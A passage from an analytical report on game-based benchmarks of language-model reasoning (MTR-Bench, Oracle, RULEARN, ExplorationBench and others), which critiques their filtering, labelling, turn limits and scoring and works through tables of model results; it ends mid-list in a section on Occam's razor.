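Fan and colleagues had GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 propose the rules for more than 2,000 games. Language models then filled in each game's code in a shared template and repaired code that failed. The template handled routine work such as checking the format of moves. The team removed games that seemed too easy or too hard for the same three models, leaving about 550. A final check removed ambiguous or badly calibrated games, which left 474. Each has five levels of difficulty, which differ mainly in the number of possible hidden states.

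The table shows the results of four models by reasoning type and structure. Each cell gives the success rates for induction, abduction and deduction, in that order.

| Structure | Qwen3-max | DeepSeek-3.2 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set | 44.2 / 26.7 / 40.0 | 44.3 / 25.0 / 37.1 | 49.6 / 24.1 / 44.6 | 62.5 / 57.5 / 71.6 |
| Sequence | 30.5 / 34.9 / 68.9 | 35.2 / 35.2 / 67.1 | 41.0 / 32.5 / 80.9 | 70.2 / 63.1 / 86.8 |
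| Tree | 42.7 / 35.1 / 65.4 | 46.9 / 33.2 / 63.2 | 54.7 / 38.3 / 63.5 | 69.1 / 72.4 / 75.4 |
| Graph | 50.9 / 38.7 / 71.1 | 63.5 / 35.7 / 81.4 | 55.1 / 47.8 / 64.6 | 64.2 / 74.9 / 85.4 |

Fan and colleagues conclude that deduction is "consistently the strongest setting for all models", and suggest this is because of training on mathematics and code. Deduction has the highest score in 13 of the 16 comparisons, often by a wide margin. On sequences, GPT-5.4 solved 80.90 per cent of the deduction games, 40.96 per cent of the induction games and 32.46 per cent of the abduction games. But on sets, three of the four models did better at induction than at deduction.

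Those three leads are only 4 to 7 points. Each deduction score for sets comes from about 90 runs (18 games at five levels each), and the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so induction may not really be ahead. Still, GPT-5.4 scores 40 points higher on deduction than on induction for sequences but has no such lead on sets, and an average over all four structures would hide this difference.

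Crossing the types with structures also controls less tightly than matching sentences or programs, because a deduction game and an induction game about sequences still have different rules, questions and hidden states. The deduction games may happen to need fewer questions or simpler answers. Comparing a few dozen games in each cell reduces the effect of any one unusual game, but it doesn't remove a difference shared by all the games in a cell.

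### How filtering affects the comparison

Fan and colleagues kept only games with success rates between 10 and 90 per cent. This makes sense for ranking models, because a game that every model or no model wins can't separate them, but it removes some of the evidence for comparing types of reasoning.

Suppose a designer starts with ten deduction games, six with a success rate of 95 per cent and four with 60 per cent. She also has ten abduction games, four with 60 per cent and six with 5 per cent. The average is 81 per cent for deduction and 27 per cent for abduction. The filter removes the six easy deduction games and the six hard abduction games, so both averages become 60 per cent and the 54-point gap disappears without any change in the models.

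The same could have happened in Fan and colleagues' benchmark, in which case the true gaps between types are wider than the published ones. Deduction has the fewest games left, which may be because many were too easy and were filtered out, or because the team started with fewer. The number of games of each type before and after filtering, and their success rates, would help settle this.

The gaps between models' scores have shrunk in a similar way. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) filtered test questions using the answers of one model at a time. With the strongest filters, all the models' scores on two datasets fell to between 35 and 45 per cent, so a few questions could change their ranking.

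Filtering questions can also disadvantage the models used to filter them. Justin Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, considers benchmarks that keep only questions few models can solve. Suppose a panel has four models, and a question is kept if fewer than two of them solve it. When exactly one of the first three solves a question, it is kept only if the fourth fails, and it then counts against the fourth. A model's effect on which questions are kept can therefore never raise its score on them.

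Claude 4.5 was on the panel used to filter the games and was also one of the models tested. Li's result doesn't apply directly, because Fan and colleagues removed hard games as well as easy ones, and a model's win may keep a hard game in the set. The filtering could therefore raise or lower each model's score. Fan and colleagues also removed games with "suspicious" differences between models, and some of those differences might have revealed a real strength in one type of reasoning.

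A designer can avoid most of these problems by checking games for errors without looking at success rates, and reporting scores for all the games that pass. If the easy games use too much computing time, she can run fewer instances of each and give those instances more weight in the average.

### Deduction with something hidden

The labels are also a problem. Fan and colleagues' definition of deduction requires complete rules and starting conditions, but in their games the model starts with only the rules and has to ask about the rest. With complete starting conditions, it would have nothing to ask. In their example game about a number from 1 to 4, the rules don't determine the number.

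The definition would work if the environment's replies counted as premises, but it would then also cover any induction or abduction game that a model can win with certainty. A game can still be mostly about deduction if choosing questions is easy and drawing conclusions from the replies is hard. A designer can check this by giving the model the replies directly.

Fan and colleagues did this as part of another test. They gave the model the answers to all the valid questions at once and asked it to solve the game. Then they asked which of these observations were unnecessary, removed them, and had the model try again. In a separate test of belief revision, the environment answered the model's second question wrongly and corrected the mistake on the next turn. The table shows the success rates across all games.

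| Model | Normal game | One wrong reply, then a correction | All answers supplied | After removing "unnecessary" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-max | 43.7% | 36.0% | 46.3% | 33.0% |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 45.5% | 40.2% | 42.5% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.2% | 36.7% | 54.8% | 37.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.2% | 57.6% | 70.8% | 48.9% |

Giving the models all the answers made little difference, and two of the models did slightly worse. This suggests that choosing questions is not the main difficulty in these games, although a long list of answers may be harder to work through than a short one. A breakdown by type would show whether the same holds for the games labelled deduction.

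The correction had a larger effect, lowering success by 5 to 17 points. Fan and colleagues take this as evidence that models often fail to update their beliefs. Part of the drop may come from the interruption itself, since adding irrelevant text to the rules and replies lowered success by 1 to 6 points. A better control would be a message on the third turn confirming that the second reply was right. The test is informative because it changes only one thing in the game, but it doesn't separate the types of reasoning. New premises can't overturn a deduction, but a correction takes a premise away, so a model may have to give up a deductive conclusion too.

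The results for unnecessary observations are harder to interpret. Models discarded 62 to 83 per cent of the observations and then did much worse, which Fan and colleagues attribute to poor judgement about which evidence is indispensable. But whether an observation is necessary depends on which others remain. When the hidden number is 3, for example, the model can discard "it equals 3" if it keeps the observations that the number is odd and greater than 2, and it can discard "it is odd" if it keeps "it equals 3". Every observation in that game is unnecessary by itself, so a model that listed them all would have followed one reasonable reading of the instruction and lost all the evidence it needed. Asking for the smallest set of observations that still gives the answer would be clearer.

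### Where planning fits

None of these designs includes planning. A designer could try to add it by hiding one element of a game such as Maze Navigation. The four-by-four grid used earlier can serve as an example, with the start at row 1, column 1, a dangerous cell at row 2, column 2, and the left and right buttons swapped.

| Type | What the model knows | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The controls and the presses D, D, L, L | Where does the player end up? | Row 3, column 3 |
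| Induction | The presses and the position after each one | How do the controls work? | Left and right are swapped |
| Abduction | The controls, and that the player safely reached row 3, column 3 in four presses | What did the player press? | D, D, L, L or L, L, D, D |
| Planning | The controls, and that the finish is at row 3, column 3 | Which four presses reach it safely? | D, D, L, L or L, L, D, D |

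The abduction and planning questions have the same information and the same two answers, so a difference in scores could come only from the wording. Shanahan relied on this equivalence when he treated planning as abduction. To separate the two, a designer has to add a detail that affects only one of them. If the designer tells the model that this player usually moves sideways first, L, L, D, D becomes the better explanation, but both sequences are still equally good plans. If there is a penalty for pressing D twice in a row, both plans incur it equally, but a longer route that avoids it could become the better plan, even though the player is no more likely to have taken that route.

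## Testing the types together in one investigation

When a test isolates one type of reasoning, its designer does the other steps of the investigation for the model. In a test of induction, for example, the designer picks the examples, so the model never has to decide which examples would be useful to see. A real investigator has to propose a hypothesis, work out what it predicts, test the prediction and revise the hypothesis. An investigator who is good at inferring rules and deriving predictions can still fail by testing the wrong things.

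The psychologist Peter Wason's 2-4-6 task, from 1960, combines induction, deduction and the choice of what to test. Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a rule, which they had to find by proposing other triples and hearing whether those fit too. People tended to suppose that the rule was "even numbers increasing by two" and to try triples such as 8, 10, 12. The real rule was any three increasing numbers, so every triple they derived from their hypothesis would fit. Their induction was reasonable and their deduction correct, but to discover their mistake they needed to try a triple that broke their own rule, such as 1, 2, 3.

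*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) gives language models a version of this task that uses words. The hidden rule is a broad category such as animals, and the first three examples come from a narrower one such as vertebrates. Twelve models each played 100 games of up to 20 turns. GPT-5.2-Chat did best, winning 75 per cent of its games, and it predicted that only 27 per cent of its tests would fit its hypothesis. Among models not trained to reason at length, that share was mostly between 66 and 82 per cent, and none won more than 41 per cent of games. Across all twelve models, the correlation between this share and success was −0.78.

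Mistakes also carry over from one step to the next. He and Chen point out that someone who derives the wrong prediction may overlook a real contradiction and keep a false hypothesis. A separate deduction score wouldn't show how often this happens. *DiG-bench* (2026), which presents a set of rule-discovery games, makes a similar argument. It notes that puzzles with fixed examples isolate rule-finding cleanly but can't measure how well a model chooses what to try next.

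### Oracle

In *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Yin, Wu and colleagues also object to testing the three inferences separately. Their benchmark, Oracle, has 96 "black boxes" (51 easy and 45 hard), each a program that computes a hidden function. The model first explores a box for a fixed number of turns, choosing an input and seeing the output each time. It then has to predict the outputs for inputs it has not tried.

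| Kind of box | What is hidden | What the model does each turn |
|---|---|---|
| Code | An algorithm | Sets the input or looks at the variables at some point in the program |
| Circuit | A network of AND, OR and NOT gates | Switches input wires on or off and sees every gate's output |
| Physics | A mechanical system | Names a time and sees where the objects are |
| Cipher | An encryption method | Submits a message and sees it encrypted |
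| Puzzle | The answer to a puzzle such as Wordle | Makes a guess and sees the reply |
| Game | An opponent's strategy | Plays a whole practice game |

At the end of a puzzle the model has to give the answer, and at the end of a game it has to score as highly as it can against the same opponent.

Yin and colleagues tested 32 models on three simple boxes and kept the 19 that scored over 80 per cent. OpenAI's o3 ranked first in five of the six kinds of box with ten turns and one attempt at each final question, and in four with 20 turns and two attempts. It scored over 70 per cent on most kinds of easy box but averaged below 40 per cent on some kinds of hard box.

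The researchers also tested students of mathematics, physics and computer science, though for several kinds the students tried only two to five boxes. With ten turns, the results were:

| Kind of box | Easy: people | Easy: best model | Hard: people | Hard: best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 96% | 78% | 3% | 53% |
| Circuit | 67% | 70% | 67% | 47% |
| Physics | 100% | 62% | 100% | 27% |
| Cipher | 100% | 64% | 67% | 0% |
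| Puzzle | 100% | 83% | 100% | 36% |
| Game | 88% | 79% | 65% | 35% |

Code is the exception because all its boxes are famous algorithms, which models often recognise after a few observations.

Yin and colleagues conclude that models can't plan an investigation and adjust the plan as results come in. In a plain-language summary of the paper, they write that today's AI "explores blindly". They describe three levels of skill: exploring at random, following a sensible but fixed plan, and adapting the plan to feedback. They place most models at the first level, the best models at the second in some situations, and none at the third.

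### One circuit in detail

One example is an easy circuit called Xor Sequence, which has eight input wires. An XOR, the operation used in Password Breaker, is on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. It can be built from the permitted gates as "A or B, and not both".

| Wire A | Wire B | A OR B | A AND B | A XOR B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Off | Off | Off |
| On | Off | On | Off | On |
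| Off | On | On | Off | On |
| On | On | On | On | Off |

OR and XOR differ only in the last row, so a model has to switch on both wires to tell them apart. OpenAI's o4-mini used its ten turns as follows:

1. All wires off.
2. Wire 1 on, then wire 2 on.
3. Wires 1 and 2 on together.
4. Wires 3 to 8, one at a time.

It then got every final question wrong. (An answer counts only if every gate is right, so the model may have understood part of the circuit.)

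The fourth query was good, but o4-mini did not follow it up. Suppose the circuit is a chain, as its name suggests, that combines wires 1 and 2, then combines the result with wire 3, and so on through seven stages. Two more queries could then check the whole chain. With all eight wires on, both inputs are on at stages 1, 3, 5 and 7. With wire 1 off and the rest on, both inputs are on at stages 2, 4 and 6. Switching on wires 3 to 8 one at a time never turns on both inputs at any stage.

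Yin and colleagues criticise o4-mini for working through the wires in order, though their own appendix recommends nearly the same procedure, testing with all wires off and then with each wire on alone. The appendix calls this sufficient for simple circuits, but it can't identify which two of the eight wires feed a single AND gate. The gate would stay off through all nine queries, leaving 28 possible pairs.

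An experiment that withheld all the outputs until the last turn gives better evidence of whether models adapt to feedback. A model that adapts should do worse without immediate feedback, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3-mini and o4-mini scored about the same with or without it on circuits and ciphers. On Xor Sequence, o4-mini also made much the same queries in both conditions.

This test works only where feedback would help a good explorer. If a cipher always replaces a given letter with the same symbol, one message containing the whole alphabet reveals the whole cipher, so the explorer gains nothing by adapting. Testing people under both conditions would show how much the feedback helps.

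The other evidence is weaker. Doubling the turns and allowing a second attempt raised average scores by more than ten points for code, circuits and puzzles but hardly at all for physics, ciphers and games. Yin and colleagues, though, blame the physics failures mainly on poor calculation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, correctly identified one motion as simple harmonic but got the coordinates wrong. Yin and colleagues also added a sentence telling models to reflect on the feedback and keep an efficient strategy. With it, o3's score on easy boxes fell from 64 to 58 per cent for circuits and rose from 26 to 33 per cent for ciphers. They infer that the flaw is fundamental, but testing one added sentence is weak evidence for that.

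### Newer models

The models in Oracle date from mid-2025 or earlier. *ExplorationBench* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent ones on a similar problem. One of its two invented worlds is a small programming language with 31 rules to discover and a misleading manual. For example, according to the manual, list positions start at zero, but they actually start at one. The language also silently changes every whole number in a program, so 100 becomes 127. After four rounds of experiments, the models write programs for 70 new tasks. In the best of three runs, Claude Opus 5 solved 89.0 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 88.1 per cent.

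One of GPT-5.6 Sol's experiments looks like the adaptive exploration that Yin and colleagues could not find. The model had already worked out how the language changes numbers, so to request position 2 it wrote 25, which the language turns into 2, and to request position −1 it wrote −28. The results contradicted the manual and showed how positions work. In that round, its score on the new tasks rose from 11.0 to 81.9 per cent.

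Exploration is still unreliable. Three runs of Kimi K3 ended with scores between 5.7 and 79.0 per cent, though every run of every model used nearly all of its 48 permitted experiments. In six of the 30 runs in this world, the model finished at least three points below a score it had reached earlier.

### RULEARN and the IDEA agent

An older benchmark gives a closer look at the separate steps. He, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *IDEA*, which appeared in the 2025 Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, created 300 puzzles by hand. The benchmark, RULEARN, has 100 puzzles in each of three environments:

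- In the Function Operator, the model finds the unknown numbers in formulas such as ax² by choosing values of x and seeing the results.
- In the Escape Room, it looks for a three-digit code. The digits are the numbers of watercolours, oils and acrylics of a certain colour in a gallery, but the model has to work that out. After each attempt, the door shows which digits are right.
- In the Reactor, it combines strings of letters under a hidden rule until it makes a target string. Under one rule, AB and CDE give CDABE, because the shorter string goes into the middle of the longer one.

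The IDEA agent uses a set of prompts to take a language model through Peirce's cycle. The model proposes a hypothesis (abduction), plans how to test or use it (deduction), and may revise it after new observations (induction). He et al. compared this with ReAct, a common method in which the model reasons before each action but doesn't have to state a hypothesis or a plan. They also tested the model after telling it the rule, and had 50 people try three puzzles each. Both the model and the people had at most 15 steps per puzzle. The table shows the success rates for GPT-4o and for people.

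| | Function Operator | Escape Room | Reactor | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with ReAct | 62% | 45% | 23% | 43% |
| GPT-4o with IDEA | 73% | 51% | 27% | 50% |
| GPT-4o, told the rule | 77% | 91% | 30% | 66% |
| People | 66% | 56% | 68% | 63% |

He and colleagues describe the gain from IDEA as about 10 per cent for the three larger models, but it was 9 points for Llama 3 70B, 7 for GPT-4o and 2 for GPT-3.5. IDEA also cut repeated actions, which generally reveal nothing new in these puzzles, by 30 per cent. The gain may not come from the cycle itself, since writing down any plan might have helped. A control that asked for as much writing without the three stages would test this.

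Three of the researchers then graded the hypotheses and plans in half the puzzles. GPT-4o's first hypothesis was right about 30 per cent of the time, and people's about 10 per cent. But about 40 per cent of people's revisions improved on the previous hypothesis, compared with fewer than 20 per cent of the models'. People solved fewer puzzles than the models in the early steps but overtook them later.

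This is some of the best evidence for testing the steps together. If the test had asked only for a first hypothesis, GPT-4o would have scored higher than people, and its weakness at revising hypotheses would not have shown. Its lead may also come partly from being more willing to guess, since He and colleagues observed that people often waited until they knew more before proposing a hypothesis.

### Recording what the model believes

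The drawback of testing with a whole investigation is that a failure does not show which step went wrong. A model that never opens the Escape Room may have formed a bad hypothesis, tried uninformative codes, ignored the feedback from the door or miscounted the paintings.

One remedy is to have the model state its hypothesis before each test, as Bertolazzi and colleagues do, because a test's usefulness depends on the hypothesis. If the rule is "animals" and the model's hypothesis is "vertebrates", testing three more vertebrates won't reveal the error, since they fit both. But if its hypothesis is "living things", testing three trees will refute it, because trees fit the hypothesis and not the rule. The researchers used a language model to compare each stated hypothesis with the true rule. Most hypotheses were too narrow, so the models being tested needed to try examples that their hypotheses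 excluded.

GameArena collects the model's guesses after the game. Hu, Li and colleagues replay the conversation up to each turn and ask the model for a ranked list of candidates or, in Bluffing, a rating on a scale from true to false. Asking afterwards can't affect how the model plays, but its answers may not match the guesses it was using during the game.

The researchers score deduction, abduction and induction from these replayed guesses. They use Taboo to test abduction because its clues are incomplete, and Bluffing to test induction because the model generalises from answers that may be false.

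They also use the lists to judge the questions in twenty questions. A good question splits the model's current candidates evenly, so they calculate:

disparity = |number of "yes" candidates − number of "no" candidates| / number of candidates

An even split gives a score of 0. The five models tested in 2024 averaged between 0.55 and 0.62, roughly the score for splitting ten candidates eight to two.

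Without the replays, Taboo would be almost useless as a test of reasoning, because the model loses if it says the target word and so can win by refusing to answer. Mistral Large won 66 per cent of its Taboo games but only 2 per cent of its games of twenty questions. The models' ranking by Taboo wins had a correlation of −0.2 with their ranking on LiveBench, a separate reasoning test, while their ranking by replayed guesses had a correlation of 0.8. Both correlations are imprecise because they are based on only five models.

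The hypotheses a model states are an imperfect guide to what it can do. In the programming world of ExplorationBench, models failed 27 per cent of the tasks for which they had correctly stated every necessary rule, and solved 35 per cent of the tasks that needed a rule they had stated incorrectly.

### Supplying the rule or the experiments

A designer can also do one step for the model and test whether it can do the rest. In RULEARN, telling GPT-4o the rule raised its success in the Escape Room from 45 to 91 per cent, so its main difficulty there was finding the rule. In the Reactor, the same help raised its success only from 23 to 30 per cent, while people who had to find the rule themselves reached 68 per cent. GPT-4o was failing at a later step there, such as working out which strings to combine.

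Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Witness*, did the same with newer models. In their puzzles, the model draws a path across a grid and must discover which paths the rules allow. A model scores higher for solving the first five levels in as few actions as people need. To check that any gain came from the rules, *Witness* also tested general advice of the same length.

| Model | No help | General advice | True rules |
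|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.9 | 63.6 | 97.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 8.0 | 9.1 | 10.1 |

Opus 5 could do nearly everything except find the rules. The result shows only that Qwen3.8-27B fails at some later step, and it may also be bad at finding rules. Both models ran with extended reasoning switched off, so Qwen might apply the rules better with it switched on.

Models may also fail at reading the board. In a separate set of games, Ning and colleagues replaced their labelled text version of the board with a raw grid of pixel values. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 22.8 to 11.0, while Opus 5's hardly changed.

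Models can do worse when given the rules than when they find them by experiment. In the programming world of ExplorationBench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 69.5 per cent of the tasks with the full list of rules but no experiments, and 88.1 per cent after its best exploration without the list. With both the list and the exploration, it solved 91.9 per cent. Experiments seem to give models practice in using the rules. In the benchmark's other world, a system of formal logic with altered rules, models with the full list solved 96 to 100 per cent of the tasks, and no model did as well by exploring.

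The third remedy is to supply good experiments. Zhang and colleagues replayed the experiments from each model's best run, so that the model saw the same results but didn't choose what to test. In the programming world, the median score fell from 67.4 per cent to 41.2 per cent with replayed experiments, and to 5.7 per cent with experiments drawn at random from templates. In the logic world, replayed experiments worked as well as the model's own, and both worked far better than random ones.

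Zhang and colleagues conclude that in the programming world, models do best when they design their own experiments. But they compare the best of three runs with a single replay, which favours the best run by luck alone. Averaging each model's three runs instead gives a median of 43.0 per cent, almost the same as for the replays. The replays used the experiments from the best run, which should have been an advantage, so choosing their own experiments may still help models. Single replays also vary a lot. Three replays of the same experiments by one model, Hy4 preview, ended at 47.1, 10.0 and 46.7 per cent. Replaying average runs as well as the best ones, several times each, would be fairer.

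## Turning games into scores

A finished game is a list of moves and replies, and the designer has to decide what to count. Li and colleagues measure how often each model wins MTR-Bench games, how many turns it needs and how many of its moves are invalid.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Success rate | games won / games played |
| Turns used | total turns in the games won / games won |
| Pairwise efficiency of A over B | games in which A took fewer turns than B / games that both won |
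| Invalid-move rate | turns with an invalid move / all turns |

Success is all or nothing, so a model that gets eleven of twelve roles right in Find the Impostors scores the same as one that asks no useful questions. The success rate for any single game is also imprecise, because there are only 30 instances at each difficulty. A model with a true success rate of 50 per cent could easily score anywhere from 33 to 67 per cent.

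Li and colleagues checked how stable the scores are by running DeepSeek-R1 16 times on four games, and found standard deviations between 0.24 and 1.04 percentage points. These are surprisingly small. If each score covers the usual 30 instances, one extra win raises it by 3.3 points, or by 1.1 after averaging over three turn limits, so even the largest deviation is smaller than the effect of one win. Repeated runs don't measure how much the score would change with different instances or games.

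### Counting turns

The average number of turns leaves out the games a model lost, so a model can look faster on harder games. In the Information Probing class, o3-mini's average rose from 8.3 turns on easy games to 10.2 on medium ones, then fell to 8.6 on hard ones. Hard games require a model to find out more, so the most likely explanation for the drop is that o3-mini won mainly the ones that happened to be short.

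Pairwise efficiency avoids this by comparing two models on games that both won. In symbols, where C is the set of those games and T is the number of turns a model took:

Eff(A, B) = (number of games in C with T_A < T_B) / |C|

Efficiency doesn't account for how many turns separate the two models. If model A wins six games one turn sooner than model B and four games ten turns later, A's efficiency is 0.6, although it used 34 more turns in total. Ties count against both models, so two models that always took the same number of turns would each score 0.

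The two measures differ on which model needs the fewest turns. Li and colleagues name R1 based on pairwise comparisons, but QwQ-32B has the lowest average, at 5.9 turns against 6.9 for R1 and 9.0 for o3-mini. Both results can be correct because each model's average covers a different set of games.

Fan and colleagues instead divide the success rate by the average number of turns in successful games.

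| Model | Success rate | Average turns | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.2% | 6.8 | 11.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.2% | 7.9 | 6.2 |
| Claude 4.5 | 73.6% | 12.9 | 5.7 |

GPT-5.4 scores higher than Claude 4.5 despite a win rate 24 points lower, because the formula gives halving the turns the same weight as doubling the wins. Few users would accept that trade. A graph of the share of games won by each turn gives the same information without fixing how much speed is worth relative to wins, and it includes the losses.

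### What a turn limit makes impossible

MTR-Bench's published success rates are averages over turn limits of 5, 10 and 15. In some games, even a perfect player can't always win within the shorter limits. Li and colleagues don't calculate how often this happens, so the figures below were calculated for this report from the rules of Find the Impostors.

The generator allows between a third and two thirds of the players to be impostors. That leaves 50 possible role assignments with 6 players, 420 with 9 and 3,498 with 12. Every valid question gets one of two replies, and every submitted list is either right or wrong. A wrong list uses up a turn but does not end the game.

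Let f(k) be the largest number of assignments that a player can be sure of solving in k turns. With one turn left, the player can only submit a list, so f(1) = 1. With more turns, there are two options:

- Ask a question. Each of the two replies leaves k − 1 turns, so the player can solve at most 2 × f(k − 1) assignments.
- Submit a list. This solves one assignment, and if it is wrong the player can solve at most f(k − 1) others.

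Asking is never worse than submitting until the last turn, so f(k) = 2^(k−1). This gives 16 assignments in 5 turns, 512 in 10 and 16,384 in 15. Dividing by the number of possible assignments, and stopping at 100 per cent, gives the highest success rate that any player could expect:

| Players | Assignments | 5 turns | 10 turns | 15 turns | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50 | 32% | 100% | 100% | 77% |
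| 9 | 420 | 4% | 100% | 100% | 68% |
| 12 | 3,498 | 0.5% | 15% | 100% | 38% |

The true ceilings may be lower. With 9 players and 10 turns, for example, nearly every question would have to split the remaining possibilities almost evenly, and a question about three players can't always do that. (A lucky selection of instances could also push a score slightly above the ceiling, since the benchmark uses only 30 of the 50 six-player assignments.)

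A model that scored 38 per cent on the 12-player game would therefore have played perfectly. The turn limit causes part of the drop in scores from easy to hard, regardless of the model's ability.

These ceilings apply only to Find the Impostors. Replies in the other nine Information Probing games can carry much more information, so the class average can exceed these ceilings. In a game about finding a hidden circle, for example, each reply is a distance accurate to ten decimal places, and a few well-chosen questions may be enough.

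The difference between games affects comparisons of reasoning types. In the version of Password Breaker worked through earlier, the planned sequence of guesses wins 80 per cent of games within 5 turns and all of them within 7, which averages 93 per cent over the three limits. A longer game gains a perfect player 20 points in Password Breaker, but nearly 100 in the 12-player version of Find the Impostors. Li and colleagues found that extra turns helped most in Information Probing, and infer that current models are strong at induction but weak at deduction and abduction. The same pattern could also appear if Information Probing games needed more turns than the others.

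Li and colleagues defend the limit of 15 turns by arguing that efficient reasoning is a mark of intelligence, that gains tend to level off at around 10 turns, and that longer conversations overflow some models' memory. These are reasonable arguments for a limit, but they don't justify averaging scores over limits that make some games unwinnable. A better design would set each game's limit a few turns above what a good player needs and report results under any shorter limits separately.

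### Invalid moves and format errors

The invalid-move rate counts mistakes equally even when their consequences are very different. According to MTR-Bench's published pseudocode, a malformed message in Find the Impostors wastes a turn, while an illegal move in Knight Battle loses the game. If a model played only ten-turn games and made one invalid move in each, its invalid-move rate would be 10 per cent in both, but it could win every game of Find the Impostors and would lose every game of Knight Battle.

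Moving off the board is invalid in Knight Battle but allowed in Maze Navigation, where it can be a clever way to test the controls. Stepping onto a dangerous cell in the maze counts as invalid, even when the model has written its move correctly and made a reasonable guess about an untested button.

Fan and colleagues are stricter about format, because one malformed message ends any of their games. The table compares the number of games that ended this way with all 2,370 games and with the games each model failed. The comparison assumes that the published counts cover the whole benchmark.

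| Model | Format errors | Share of all games | Share of failed games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-max | 171 | 7% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 195 | 8% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 | 122 | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 316 | 13% | 52% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most successful model, lost more games through bad formatting than through wrong answers. Its success rate was 74 per cent, and would have been 88 per cent if it had won all the games it lost through bad formatting. Excluding those games gives 86 per cent, but that probably overstates its ability, because a model has more chances to make a formatting mistake in long, difficult games. Running out of turns had little effect, ending at most 20 games per model.

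The interface can affect a score as much as the choice of model does. In *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025), language models played chess by issuing commands to see the board, list the legal moves or make a move. OpenAI's o4-mini, on its low reasoning setting, scored 73 per cent against a player that moved at random. It scored 97 per cent under the same rules and against the same opponent when the prompt already contained the board and the legal moves, so that the model only had to choose one.

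Kolasani and colleagues also combined DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which often broke the format, with GPT-4.1-mini, a weaker player that followed it well. The stronger models suggested moves and GPT-4.1-mini wrote the final command. Every game then finished properly, and the combination won far more often than the stronger models had alone, whose earlier losses had come partly from badly written commands rather than bad play. A simpler remedy is to let a model correct a malformed message a few times without penalty and to report the errors separately.

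### Random opponents and random players

Another weakness of MTR-Bench is that the opponent in its planning games plays at random. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest stronger opponents as future work. In chess, Kolasani and colleagues tried both random and stronger opponents. On its low reasoning setting, o3 won 90 per cent of 30 games against the random player and drew the rest. They then used a chess engine with adjustable strength to estimate its rating at about 758, which makes it a mediocre player despite its near-perfect record against random moves. The average chess.com user is rated 611 and the top player 2839.

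Games against random opponents also can't distinguish between strong models, which all score close to 100 per cent. They are more useful as a first test of whether a model can finish a game, which is how Kolasani and colleagues use them.

How a benchmark counts draws can affect the ranking too. *LLM CHESS* uses the formula

score = ½ × (wins − losses) / games + ½

so a draw is worth half a win. Qwen2.5-Max won none of its games against the random player, but drew 97 per cent and scored 48 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 won 23 per cent and scored only 32, because it lost 60 per cent through failures to follow instructions. A reader interested in planning would probably want to know that R1 was the only one of the two to deliver checkmate.

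A success rate against any opponent needs a baseline, the score a player with no skill would get. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) uses both a player that picks legal moves at random and Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, as reference points. MTR-Bench has neither for its planning games. If two random players played Knight Battle against each other, each would presumably win some games, so not all of a model's wins there reflect planning. A model that often makes illegal moves could also score below a random player that makes only legal ones, even if the model chooses its legal moves well.

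For Find the Impostors, the baseline is easy to work out. A player who asks no questions and submits a different permitted list each turn wins 10, 20 and 30 per cent of six-player games within the three limits, or 20 per cent on average. With 12 players, the average is 0.3 per cent. Together with the ceilings, these baselines make it possible to adjust a score:

adjusted score = (score − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

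Suppose a model wins 60 per cent of the six-player games and 30 per cent of the 12-player games. Its adjusted score is (60 − 20) / (77 − 20), or 70 per cent, in the six-player games and (30 − 0.3) / (38 − 0.3), or 79 per cent, in the 12-player games. The model's raw score is half as high in the harder 12-player games, but it comes closer to perfect play.

Designers can also score each move separately. Kolasani and colleagues used a chess engine to estimate the chance of winning before and after every move, and called a drop of 30 percentage points or more a blunder. GPT-4.1-mini blundered on 31 per cent of its moves and o4-mini, on its medium setting, on 4 per cent. A lucky reply from the opponent affects this measure less than it affects the game's result. The measure would take little work to add to Knight Battle, whose easy board has only 2,520 combinations of knight positions and side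 to move. A program could find the best move in each of them, and could also serve as a perfect opponent.

### Comparing models with people

Li and colleagues offer Codeforces ratings in place of human results, but the ratings measure a different task. The versions of a game with 6 and 12 players share one rating, and the games from the *New York Times* have none. A rating also can't be compared with a success rate. A model that wins 40 per cent of games based on problems rated 2400 might be better or worse than a programmer with that rating, depending on how many of the games the programmer would win within the same turn limits.

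The chess ratings are a better comparison because they put models and people on one scale, although that scale depends on the engine maker's estimate of how each engine level compares with human players. For games without ratings, the only good way to compare models with people is to have people play under the same rules as the models, as the Oracle and RULEARN studies did on a small scale.

### When several answers fit the evidence

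When several hypotheses explain the same evidence, as often happens in induction and abduction, the scoring rule has to say which of them count. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, compare a lenient rule with a strict one and add a measure of simplicity. (Occam's razor is the principle that simpler explanations are better, other things being equal.)

Their puzzles describe an invented world as a tree of categories, with statements such as "each gergit is a dalpist". A program hides some of the facts and generates observations that the hidden facts would explain. The model has to propose hypotheses that explain all the observations. In an inductive puzzle, the observations are that three dalpists are rainy, and the hidden fact is that all dalpists are rainy. In an abductive puzzle, dalpists are known to be brown, rainy and liquid, the observations are that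 Jerry is all three, and the hidden fact is that Jerry is a dalpist.

Sun and Saparov score each answer in three ways:

- Weak accuracy: the hypotheses explain every observation.
- Strong accuracy: the hypotheses are exactly the hidden facts.
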